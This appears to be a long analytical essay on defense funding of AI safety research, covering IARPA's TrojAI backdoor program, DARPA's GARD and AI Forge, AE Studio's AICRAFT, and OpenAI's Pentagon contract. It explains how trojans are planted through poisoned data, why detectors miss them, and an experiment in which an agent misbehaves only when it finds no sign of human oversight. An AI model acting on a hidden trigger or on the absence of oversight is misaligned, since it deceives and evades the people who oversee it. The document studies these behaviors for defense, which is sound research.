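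A sponsor's power to steer a field probably depends on how much of the field it funds. Decades ago, according to The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?*, a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, questioned the effect of the Pentagon's outsized share of federal support for computer science. The committee welcomed the growth in that support, which had risen nearly tenfold since 1976. AI safety researchers can still usually look elsewhere for money, but that would become harder if defense funding grew to the scale its supporters hope for.

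## IARPA's TrojAI program and the pull toward adversarial threats

Opponents of defense money say it pulls safety research toward enemy attacks and away from AI systems that go wrong on their own. IARPA's Trojans in Artificial Intelligence program (TrojAI) is a good test of that claim. An intelligence agency chose the problem of an enemy tampering with a model, but a tampered model also resembles what many alignment researchers fear most, a model that behaves well in every test and later does something else. If research on enemy attacks also helps with systems that go wrong on their own, TrojAI's research should have helped.

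### How someone plants a trojan

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data. For example, an attacker could add a small red shape to some pictures of stop signs, relabel them as speed limit signs and mix them in with the ordinary pictures. The trained model then misreads any stop sign with the red shape but still reads normal ones correctly, so its owner won't notice the problem by testing it on ordinary pictures. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a military case in which an AI that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

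In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes models that answered a question correctly and then, if the trigger was present, added an advertisement for a made-up product related to the question. The models even wrote advertisements that weren't in their training data.

### A program for buyers of AI

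IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, and work began in 2020. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army posts TrojAI program information*, the Army Research Office, which ran the call for proposals with IARPA, expected the effort to last two years. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to cover more kinds of models and to study how to remove trojans as well as detect them.

The program assumed that a government office had obtained a model from someone else and couldn't see how they had trained it. Researchers had to inspect the finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan. Looking for poisoned examples in the training data was mostly out of scope.

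Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, SRI International and Peraton led the four research teams, which included people from Purdue, Indiana University, Boston University and several other universities. A separate group of testers, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built 19,264 models for the teams to inspect, about half of which contained trojans. The testers started with image classifiers in 2020 and went on to language tasks, object detection, malware detection and simulated agents that navigate a small world. In 2024 they moved to large language models.

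In each round, the testers released some models with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept others hidden on a NIST server. Teams uploaded their software, and the server ran it without internet access on the hidden models. People outside the program could also download the released models and enter. TrojAI therefore worked much more like a research grant than a product contract, producing public data, public scores and more than a hundred papers. But Kristopher Reese, the program manager, told AFCEA, a defense communications association, that he hoped for an eventual commercial antivirus system for AI models.

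### Three ways to look for one

The most successful method was trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger from the model's behavior. For an image classifier, the detector starts with a random patch, pastes it onto many pictures and adjusts it step by step to make one wrong answer more likely. If a small patch changes the answer on nearly every picture, the model probably has a trojan. This takes a lot of computing and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, which isn't true of a trigger that gives the whole picture a sepia tint.

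For language models, the Purdue team developed a tool called BAIT, which reconstructs the planted response instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer a trigger with one fixed sentence. Given the first word of that sentence, the model assigns high probability to the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token (a word or part of one) in the vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for a suspiciously predictable continuation.

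Weight analysis detects trojans from a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, without running the model. Planting a trojan shifts some of these weights. Detectors compute statistics on the weights, such as averages, extremes and eigenvalues, and learn from labeled examples which patterns go with a trojan. This is fast and works well on small models, but in large ones the shift is too slight to stand out.

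Other detectors examine internal activity, meaning the values a model computes while it processes an input. The testers tried a simple one, the linear probe, on 40 language models. They separately averaged the values from inputs that set off the trojan and from inputs that didn't, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. How far a new input's values lie along that direction indicates whether the trojan is active. The probes worked very well, and in most models the signal was clear by the fourth of 32 layers. But the testers needed to know the trigger to collect the examples. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features that people can often interpret. They used these without any information about the trigger, and in the one trojaned model they examined this way, they couldn't conclude that any feature belonged to the trojan.

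### How well the detectors did

The main score was ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020), a message to participants, reports that the top entry in the first round reached 0.97 on unseen models. The table shows the best trigger inversion results that Reese and colleagues list for selected rounds.

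| Round | Models in the test set | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging whether text is positive or negative, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

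The perfect score on language models is less impressive than it looks, because the test set had only 12 models and each trojan tied a fixed trigger to a fixed response, which is exactly what BAIT looks for. The testers later took the four detectors with perfect scores and ran them on another small set of models, whose trojans responded less reliably to the trigger. The results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. A similar change affected the question-answering detectors much less, typically lowering their scores by less than 0.05.

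Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The largest models they tested had 9 billion parameters, and they list larger models, reasoning models and AI agents among the gaps. Removing a trojan was harder than finding one. In a December 2024 snapshot of the language model results, the best entry scored 0.52 for removal, where 1 means that the trojan is gone and the model has lost no ability.

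The threat also remained mostly hypothetical. When researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks. That could change, and an intelligence agency has good reason to prepare in advance. But the program spent years on an attack nobody had seen outside a laboratory, which matters in a field with few researchers.

### GARD and the altered stop sign

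DARPA's program on Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) also began with adversaries, in this case attackers who leave the model alone and alter its inputs. DARPA (2019) cited a stop sign that someone had altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, and called the problem an "acute safety challenge". Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams, in what Intel described as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. Like TrojAI, GARD produced public tools. These included Armory, which lets researchers test their defenses against known attacks, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that academics were already sharing before DARPA paid to improve it (DARPA, 2021). Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that an attacker's goal is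 "to fool an AI system". A car that misreads a sign with stickers on it may also misread one covered in snow, so some of this work could help with ordinary accidents, but it is less useful when a model reads the sign correctly and ignores it for a bad reason.

### When nobody planted anything

Alignment researchers worry that training a model by rewarding some behavior might also give it a bad aim that its developers never intended. If the model could also predict that they would correct it, it might behave well until they no longer could. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the moment when it stops behaving well a "treacherous turn".

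TrojAI's testers tried to produce a treacherous turn by training agents in simple simulated worlds that contained a stand-in for a human observer, with rewards that made such a turn worthwhile. No agent developed one through ordinary training, but the testers then found that they could easily plant the same behavior by poisoning the data. The failure is only slightly reassuring, because these were tiny agents in toy worlds. But the contrast shows why trojans are so convenient to study. Researchers can make thousands of models with a planted trojan and know the right answer for each, while nobody knows how to reliably get a hidden aim to arise through ordinary training.

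Some measures that protect a buyer from an attacker do nothing about a hidden aim that arises in training. Reese and colleagues, for example, recommend checking where data and models come from and watching for disloyal insiders. A company with clean data and trustworthy staff could still train a model that has a hidden aim.

The detectors have a similar problem. BAIT needs a fixed response, but a model with an aim could pursue it in different words every time. Trigger inversion needs a trigger, and a model might act on any sign that nobody is watching. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment close to this, AdaptiveBackdoor, in which researchers planted a trojan that made an AI agent look for evidence of human oversight, such as a setting that required a person's confirmation, and misbehave only if it found none. A search for the trigger would find no patch or phrase. Weight analysis typically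 needs clean models for comparison, and there won't be any if the usual way of training gives every model the same bad aim.

Linear probes look more promising, because they don't require the trigger to have any particular form. But they also did worse when the planted behavior was less closely tied to the trigger. The best probe for each trojan averaged 0.998 when the response always came right after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. An aim that only occasionally affects a model's choices would presumably be even harder to detect.

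### Borrowing the planted answer

The practice of planting something in a model and asking other people to find it carries over best from trojan research, and researchers who study hidden aims now use it too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and set up a blind game in which auditors tried to discover it. They analyzed eight auditing techniques, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). The hidden objective involved quirks in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense.

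This game has since become a test for new methods. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the words a model favors before and after additional training. Applied to the model from the auditing game, it picked out "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another of the quirks. A developer can easily make this comparison because it has the earlier version of its own model, but the buyer in TrojAI's scenario might not have that version.

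*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) also plants aims in models. The three aims were to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's astronomy, and to promote the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Promoting the dessert closely resembles the advertisements in TrojAI. The researchers compared each model's internal activity with that of a panel of other models and isolated the part that the panel couldn't account for. When they suppressed that part strongly enough, the planted behavior disappeared. But they had made sure that no model on the panel shared the planted aims. If ordinary training gave all the models the same bad aim, the comparison would probably miss it, just as weight analysis would.

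A language model can also answer questions about itself, which TrojAI's image classifiers couldn't. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tests whether training can make models admit to a hidden objective. The researchers put the objective in the model's instructions, for example to book only American Airlines flights even when other airlines were far cheaper, and questioned the model after it had carried out the task. To make the test harder, they sometimes gave the model a decoy objective that would explain its suspicious behavior. This is a useful test of honesty about instructions, but a model might not be able to report an aim that it learned in training and that nobody put into words.

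All these tests could be too easy because planting an aim in a model may leave traces that make it easier to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that *AuditBench* (2026) cites, reported that narrow fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on one topic) leaves "clearly readable traces" in a model's activity. TrojAI's testers had similarly found that trojans were much easier to detect when they added them to an existing model than when they trained the whole model from scratch, because a detector could examine what had changed. An aim that developed gradually over months of varied training might leave no such traces. So a method could pass these tests and still miss natural aims, though one that fails them is unlikely to work on natural aims either.

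### Did the money bend the research?

Supporters can say that IARPA paid for something useful that nobody else was providing. Reese and colleagues describe research on backdoors as "in its infancy" when TrojAI began. A university laboratory would struggle to train 19,000 models for inspection, or to spend years running a secure server for other people's detectors. The program's data is public, so anyone studying hidden aims in AI models can use it.

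The claim that civilian funders had neglected the problem is harder to support. Academics had published several attacks and defenses by 2018, so someone was funding the work. Any shortage of research may just reflect how new the field was, and nobody has shown that civilian funders turned such proposals down. The program's public benefits also had limits, since Reese and colleagues admit they engaged the wider research community less than they had hoped.

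Opponents can point to how the program treated models that developed faults without sabotage. Detectors kept raising false alarms on clean models, and some of these models did have real faults. They had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a shortcut can behave much like a trojan. One clean image classifier performed markedly differently on military facilities when the pictures were taken between eight and nine in the morning. Someone who wants safe AI would count this as a discovery, but the program's job was to find sabotage, so it at first treated such faults as a source of error. The testers tried to build models with fewer of them to test the detectors more fairly.

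They did come to take these "natural trojans" seriously. Reese and colleagues write that the discovery ended up "blurring the line between a flawed model and a maliciously attacked one", and that some of their methods can help fix safety flaws. But this work didn't get far in language models. The final report's chapter on natural trojans in these models analyzes only models with planted trojans and leaves natural ones to future research. The search for a treacherous turn also never became a scored round. A funder more worried about accidents might have made either line of research the center of the program.

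IARPA defined the problem by what a spy agency fears, but that doesn't show that its money pulled anyone away from other safety research. Many of TrojAI's papers appeared at computer security conferences, which usually focus on attackers, and the researchers who wrote them might never have worked on alignment. Other papers on the program's list have little to do with trojans and cover when it helps to combine several models, how to prune a neural network, and what causes accidents in self-driving cars. It seems that some researchers took IARPA's money and continued to pursue their own interests, which is the opposite of what the bent-agenda argument predicts.

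The agencies may have the records to settle this. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) asked for short concept papers first and accepted full proposals only by invitation, so there should be a list of unsuccessful applicants. Someone could compare their publications over the next five years with those of the funded researchers. If the unsuccessful applicants turned to shortcuts, accidents and unintended aims while the funded researchers kept studying attackers, the money changed the direction of the research. If both groups kept working on backdoors, the funded researchers would probably have done so without the money. Civilian funders' records from the same years would show whether they had rejected proposals like TrojAI's.

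Whether the tools help with alignment is a separate question, which researchers could start testing now by running TrojAI's detectors on the models from the auditing games. Success would show that tools built to counter adversaries can find a hidden goal that someone planted. A harder test would be for a detector to flag a hidden goal before anyone knew about it, in a model that everyone later agreed had acquired the goal in ordinary training.

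## AICRAFT, the DARPA project for alignment researchers

IARPA chose the problem that TrojAI's researchers worked on. In March 2026, AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research group, offered alignment researchers the chance to test their own ideas with DARPA funding. It posted the offer on LessWrong, an online forum where many of them publish, and one reader objected that the offer didn't belong on a forum about AI safety.

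### Two-week pilots

Under AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent), AE Studio planned to select six researchers and lend each a managed team of engineers for two weeks. The researcher would spend about two hours a week planning the experiment and watching demonstrations, while the engineers would spend at least 60 hours building and running it. Each researcher would receive $1,000 for roughly four hours' work. AE Studio would then recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension.

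AE Studio reasoned that alignment researchers have more ideas than time, because they either run experiments themselves or manage the people who do. The United States has many more machine learning engineers than alignment experts. If those engineers could work with very little supervision, the field could test many more ideas. AE Studio especially wanted risky ideas that an employer or an ordinary funder wouldn't support, and it counted a quick refutation as a success.

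Two weeks is enough time to try a new way of training a small model, but not to study some of the harder problems, such as whether a model picks up a hidden aim over months of ordinary training.

AE Studio called AICRAFT the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment research community. That is true only in a narrow sense, since DARPA had helped fund an alignment paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ten years earlier. AICRAFT was new because DARPA was funding a project aimed at people who call themselves alignment researchers, and because AE Studio advertised it where they would see it.

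Applicants were to hear back by late April. AE Studio does not appear to have announced whom it chose or the results of the pilots. Its website lists its papers, press coverage and government credentials, but no results from AICRAFT.

A second program of the same kind apparently followed. In a post that seems to date from after June 2026, Mike Vaiana of AE Studio announced a "new government-funded research program" with six researchers, two-week sprints and a chance of longer funding. In his summary, he doesn't name the funding agency or say whether the program continues AICRAFT. Applicants had a narrower choice of topic this time, since they had to address one of six questions that AE Studio set. This may concern people who share Kuipers's worry about a slippery slope. But AE Studio is an alignment group, and it may have learned that open calls attract proposals too scattered to compare.

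### The argument in the comments

The main critic on LessWrong was a commenter who opposes war in general. This person argued that militaries are about the worst actors for misusing AI and that they want AI that is dangerous by design. The commenter compared the post to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference for help with greener drilling, and added that DARPA belongs to a government whose actions in Iran and Venezuela broke international law.

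In the commenter's view, a model that reliably does what a military wants is aligned in the narrow sense, but is as dangerous as the military wants it to be. The commenter therefore thought AI also needs firm principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace and to obeying the law.

A defender of the project replied that AICRAFT was category 6.1 research, the same kind of fundamental science that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds, and that anyone who rejects it because the military might use the results should want all basic alignment research to stop. The argument about military use is strong, because the Pentagon can read any published paper, whoever funded it. The comparison to NSF science is weaker, because Widder and colleagues found that even calls for basic research proposals reward military relevance, and AE Studio's own post justified the project by what military deployment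 requires.

Defenders also argued that the Pentagon will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, so refusing only makes those systems less well aligned. They accused the critic of caring more about avoiding complicity than about outcomes, and dismissed the idea of giving AI a commitment to peace as a wish rather than a technical proposal.

This last reply was too quick, since labs already train models to follow written principles, with imperfect results. But the Pentagon wouldn't want the model the critic proposes. It already objects to labs' usage policies, and it would object even more to a model that declined lawful orders because it valued peace. So a researcher who wants to build such a model will have to find another funder, which supports the critic's conclusion about the money.

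### Two older debates

LessWrong users had earlier discussed whether it would be good for key parts of the US military to take catastrophic risk from misaligned AI seriously. One user in favor wanted analysts and program managers to read introductions to AI safety and work out when an advanced system should trigger regulation, as happens with nuclear technology. The user admitted that officials might pick up a garbled version of the ideas, but saw that as a risk to manage rather than a reason to stay away.

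Another commenter was more wary, citing Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, a 1966 book on how states bargain through threats. If foreign governments learn that the Pentagon badly wants to prevent some outcome, they can demand concessions for helping to prevent it. A third feared aligned AI as much as misaligned AI, because it might be aligned with the Chinese government or, somewhat less bad, with the US Army. This fear resembles the objection to AICRAFT, and technical progress would not resolve it.

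In 2025 someone on the forum proposed that the Pentagon do its own alignment research. They argued that labs resent being told to put more money and chips into safety because they could use them to make their models more capable. Government research would increase the total amount of safety research without requiring the labs to give anything up.

A reply challenged both steps. It argued that safety and capability often improve together, so labs don't face a simple trade-off. It also argued that safety, like software security, is hard to add to a finished system, so the people working on it need to work alongside the people building the model. Neither side mentioned that alignment researchers, like money, are in short supply, and that a Pentagon laboratory would have to hire from the same small pool as everyone else.

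### Who would own the results?

Several readers asked practical questions rather than ethical ones. One asked who would judge the proposals, who would decide whether to expand the program, and what those people thought the alignment problem was. The last question matters because making today's language models more reliable is a very different goal from aligning future systems that will themselves design AI. AE Studio answered that it would judge the proposals and wanted many kinds of ideas, but hesitated to be more concrete. It did not say who at DARPA would decide on expansion or what that person hoped for.

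Another reader pointed out that AE Studio had promised participants a final report but hadn't mentioned data or code. Data and code are often the most useful results of alignment research. If a project produces a better way to train a model, for example, other people need the training code to check it. The reader also asked whether AE Studio, the researcher or the government would own the work, and what it would take to get permission to publish. Nobody in the thread answered these questions.

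These questions matter because a research grant is easier to defend than a product contract largely when the results can be published openly. AICRAFT's purpose resembled that of a grant, but its participants had to sign subcontractor agreements with a company. If those agreements let researchers publish everything, the critic's fellow citizens and foreign colleagues would benefit as much as the Pentagon. If they didn't, a participant would have given a military agency an idea for $1,000 and might be unable to show it to anyone else. AE Studio could have answered these questions by posting the standard agreement.

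AE Studio also has a commercial interest. It says on its website that government marketplaces run by DARPA, IARPA and the Pentagon's AI office have assessed its work as "awardable", which makes the work eligible for a contract but doesn't guarantee one. The Pentagon listing is for GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), one of the company's alignment methods. This interest doesn't make its case for defense money wrong, but the company was promoting the program, choosing the participants and supplying the engineers, and it stood to gain if DARPA expanded the work.

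### If someone else would do it anyway

The claim that the Pentagon will build AI regardless is a version of the replaceability argument. To see how much it proves, compare what happens if a researcher takes part with what happens if the researcher refuses. The value of taking part is

*(B − B′) − (H − H′) − C*

Here *B* is the safety benefit if the researcher does the work, and *B′* is the benefit if the researcher refuses and somebody else may do it instead. *H* and *H′* are the military harm in the same two cases, for example from weapons that become easier to use. *C* covers downsides for the researcher that don't depend on who the substitute would have been, such as a damaged reputation or the gradual change in outlook that Kuipers described.

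The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose the work would bring 10 units of safety benefit, 6 of military harm, and 2 of other drawbacks.

| If the researcher refuses | Safety benefit gained by taking part | Military harm added | Other costs | Value of taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does the work | 10 | 6 | 2 | +2 |
| A substitute achieves 40% of the safety benefit and does all of the harm | 6 | 0 | 2 | +4 |
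| A substitute achieves 40% of the benefit and does 40% of the harm | 6 | 3.6 | 2 | +0.4 |
| A substitute does equally good work | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

People usually bring up replaceability to show that taking part does no extra harm. The bottom row shows that this is correct if an equally good substitute is waiting, but then taking part does no extra good either. Only the other costs are left, and the researcher should refuse. (The sum leaves out whatever the substitute would do with the free time, which might be worth something.)

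Supporters' argument therefore depends on the second row, where the substitute is much worse at safety but just as useful to the military. A careless engineer might, for example, produce a targeting system that works well enough to deploy but fails in ways nobody tested for. In alignment research, however, the benefit and the harm often both come from making the model do what its operator intends. A substitute who is worse at that also gives the military less, as in the third row, and most of the advantage disappears. If the harm were larger than the benefit, the third row would be negative.

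AICRAFT's selection rule makes it harder to argue that the harm would happen anyway. AE Studio wanted ideas that would go untested without the program. The Pentagon would go on building AI without a successful applicant, but it wouldn't get that applicant's idea. A defender of taking the money therefore has to argue that the idea does more good than harm, which may well be true for many alignment ideas.

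This arithmetic assumes each researcher decides alone. If most refused together, the Pentagon would struggle to find good substitutes because, as AE Studio itself pointed out, there are so few alignment researchers.

### Does the Pentagon need aligned AI?

AE Studio's most ambitious claim was that military needs will drive alignment research. It wrote that a military can't field a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions, so the Pentagon will have to pay for solutions, even if it doesn't call the problem alignment.

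Judd Rosenblatt, the company's chief executive, had made a related case in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (2025). He argued that alignment techniques often make models better, though policymakers tend to think safety reduces performance. He compared alignment to the F-16, a fighter whose designers insisted on a light airframe. Military leaders at first thought this naive, but the plane went on to outfight heavier ones. His main example from AI was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it as an alignment technique, and labs adopted it largely because it made their models more useful.

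Rosenblatt also lists ten recent papers in which, he says, alignment work improved performance. Some fit that description well, such as one on a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers and makes them more honest and less harmful. Others are hard to tell apart from ordinary capability research, since getting better at math or planning doesn't necessarily make a model safer. One trains models to criticize wrong solutions to math problems, and another has a model evolve better plans by generating and recombining its own answers.

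If Rosenblatt is right, opponents have a stronger case on capability spillover, because he gives the effect they fear as a reason to fund the research. The F-16 comparison supports their case, since the designers' supposedly idealistic constraint produced a better fighter plane. Supporters would have to argue that a more effective and more controllable military is good on balance, as some of them believe.

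The Pentagon's orders are the best test of whether it feels the need AE Studio describes. On January 9, 2026, it issued three memoranda that set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. One was the AI strategy memo in which Hegseth ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the surrounding lines, in which Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race, that "speed wins", and that the Pentagon must treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables".

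Hegseth may not have meant alignment in the researchers' sense. In a passage about cycle times, "imperfect alignment" could also refer to offices that haven't fully coordinated their plans. That reading would make the sentence less alarming, but the order of priorities would be much the same. The Department of War memo also required its leading AI projects to demonstrate progress to the deputy secretary every month and to deliver something to users within six months. Each military service, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow soon after.

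*The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy*, published in Inkstick, concluded that the memo measures success by the rate of adoption and "not by reliability or performance". That goes a little too far, because a system that fails in front of its users every month won't last long. But while demonstrations would catch a model that crashes or gives useless answers, they would probably miss one that behaves well until conditions change. AE Studio was counting on the Pentagon to care about that second kind of failure.

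The Pentagon has also shown that it can field large language models without proof that they are reliable. When it announced its agreements for classified networks in May 2026, nobody could reliably rule out a hidden aim in such a model. At most, the need for reliability creates demand for research that runs alongside deployment, and officials may or may not wait for the results.

That demand exists. In June 2026 DARPA and NSF launched a program to make AI more reliable and predictable when the stakes are high, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that evaluates AI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes 15 research challenges that the agency drew up with AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The challenges fall under interpretability (understanding how models reach their outputs), adversarial robustness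 and AI control. For AI control, DARPA wants evidence that a model's behavior stays within known bounds, as well as groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems".

Most alignment researchers would recognize that as their own problem. It also counts against the claim that defense money steers all research toward enemy attacks, since only the robustness challenges are explicitly about an attacker. But DARPA says openly that it hopes the research will help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster.

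### How much money there is

AICRAFT provides almost no evidence about whether defense money would transform the field, because the stipends for all six researchers totaled $6,000. AE Studio presented the project as a first step that might lead to government investment on a scale philanthropy can't match.

AI Forge comes closer to that. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), a letter that AE Studio shared on LessWrong, DARPA program manager Matthew Marge told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute and an international group of governments, companies and philanthropists, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The average award was about £450,000, and the ceiling was £1 million. Even the smallest AI Forge award would be larger than that average, and about a dozen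 awards of $3 million would match the whole first round.

Marge's letter gave neither the number of awards nor a total budget, so the comparison is limited. It does show that a civilian fund can already operate on a scale that matters, which weakens the claim that only a military can. The AI Alignment Foundation, a nonprofit that AE Studio founded to pursue neglected ideas, lists the UK institute, the Amaranth Foundation and Anthropic among its funders. Unusual ideas can evidently get funding without DARPA, at least when an established group proposes them.

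AI Forge, the larger program, also has narrower entry rules. An individual could apply to AICRAFT with a 500-word abstract, but for AI Forge, DARPA asked each American university for a single response authorized by a senior official such as the provost. Independent researchers, who do a good deal of alignment work, would need a university to take them on. DARPA also plans to connect the universities with AI companies that can supply computing power and models, which many academics lack and some may value more than the funding.

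### How long it lasts

Defense money reaches researchers through particular programs, and those programs end, even though Congress funds the military every year. An AICRAFT pilot ran for two weeks, and some got three more months. AI Forge projects last up to a year, and DARPA will revisit its list of challenges every six months. Agencies sometimes extend programs they like, as IARPA did with TrojAI, but researchers can't count on it.

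The Pentagon can also end a program while its overall budget is growing. In 2025 it closed the Minerva Research Initiative, the social science program whose grant calls Widder and colleagues studied, along with the rest of its social science funding, and canceled projects already under way. Minerva had started in 2008 and outlasted several changes of government, a better record than that of many philanthropic programs. Its grantees still lost their funding when officials decided that the subject was no longer a priority.

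Alignment research could suffer the same fate if officials saw it as political. In the January memo, Hegseth dismissed earlier thinking about responsible AI as "utopian idealism". Rosenblatt noticed a similar mood in Washington in early 2025, when Vice President JD Vance was urging governments to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. He advised researchers to present alignment as a competitive advantage. That advice may help them win grants, but it also makes the case for funding depend on what the current administration wants to hear.

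The AI Forge awards are most useful for work that can finish within a year, such as a large experiment that needs expensive computing time. They are poorly suited to training people. An American PhD usually takes about five years, so a professor who hired a student on one of these awards would have to find other funding for the remaining four.

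## OpenAI's contract and the request for fewer refusals

AICRAFT and AI Forge pay researchers to produce knowledge, whereas OpenAI has a contract to supply the Pentagon with a product. Someone therefore has to decide what the model does when a soldier asks for something OpenAI trained it to decline. In September 2026, The Intercept published a contract document in which the Pentagon sought models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it never agreed to that wording.

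### From a ban to classified networks

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI then dropped the general ban on military use but still told users not to harm people, for example by developing or using weapons. A spokesperson said the company wanted to make its rules clearer and to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA.

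Defending software against hackers is among the easiest military work to justify, but the new wording allowed much more. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, said the wording emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law," whereas the old policy had plainly ruled out military work. Lucy Suchman, who later worked on the study of Pentagon grant calls, thought OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it avoided work on weapons, narrowly defined. She considered that distinction disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems around it.

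OpenAI's work moved much closer to weapons in December 2024, when it announced a partnership with Anduril, a defense company, to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's drone data. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that the aim was to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". If "respond" includes shooting a drone down, the system is a defensive weapon.

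The $200 million prototype agreement followed in July 2025. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an expanded version that put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Hours earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to give up its red lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

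These steps look a lot like Kuipers's slippery slope, except that they took two years instead of ten or twenty. OpenAI would say it changed its mind for good reasons, chiefly that the military needs strong models because its adversaries are adopting them.

### The protections OpenAI describes

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the signing, sets out three red lines. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes".

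OpenAI says its red lines hold anyway, because it doesn't rely on the contract alone. It runs the models in the cloud, not on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the layers of training, filters and monitoring around a model. These include classifiers, programs that check how people are using the model. Engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

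The February 27 amendment, which The Intercept obtained, confirms that OpenAI engineers will work inside the military and may go to combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". Supporters of defense money hope for this kind of access. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI oversees the Pentagon's use of the models or the Pentagon oversees OpenAI.

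### The loopholes

The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. *All Lawful Use*, an analysis on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that the Pentagon can change many of these rules whenever it wants. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today", so the old standards would still apply.

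*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the published wording cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons without freezing it. Procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman is more cautious. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), she notes that the contract cites the January 25, 2023 version, which gives OpenAI's reading limited support, but that the answer depends on wording OpenAI hasn't published. The question became practical in June, when the White House ordered an update to the directive.

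OpenAI also argues that its cloud-only deal rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon with a good connection could in principle take instructions from a data center. A model in the cloud can also propose targets for a person to approve.

The first version of the contract barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that the government can lawfully buy huge amounts of data about Americans from brokers. Using AI to analyze that data may amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add protections after a public backlash. Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance",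 and the Pentagon "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking with purchased data.

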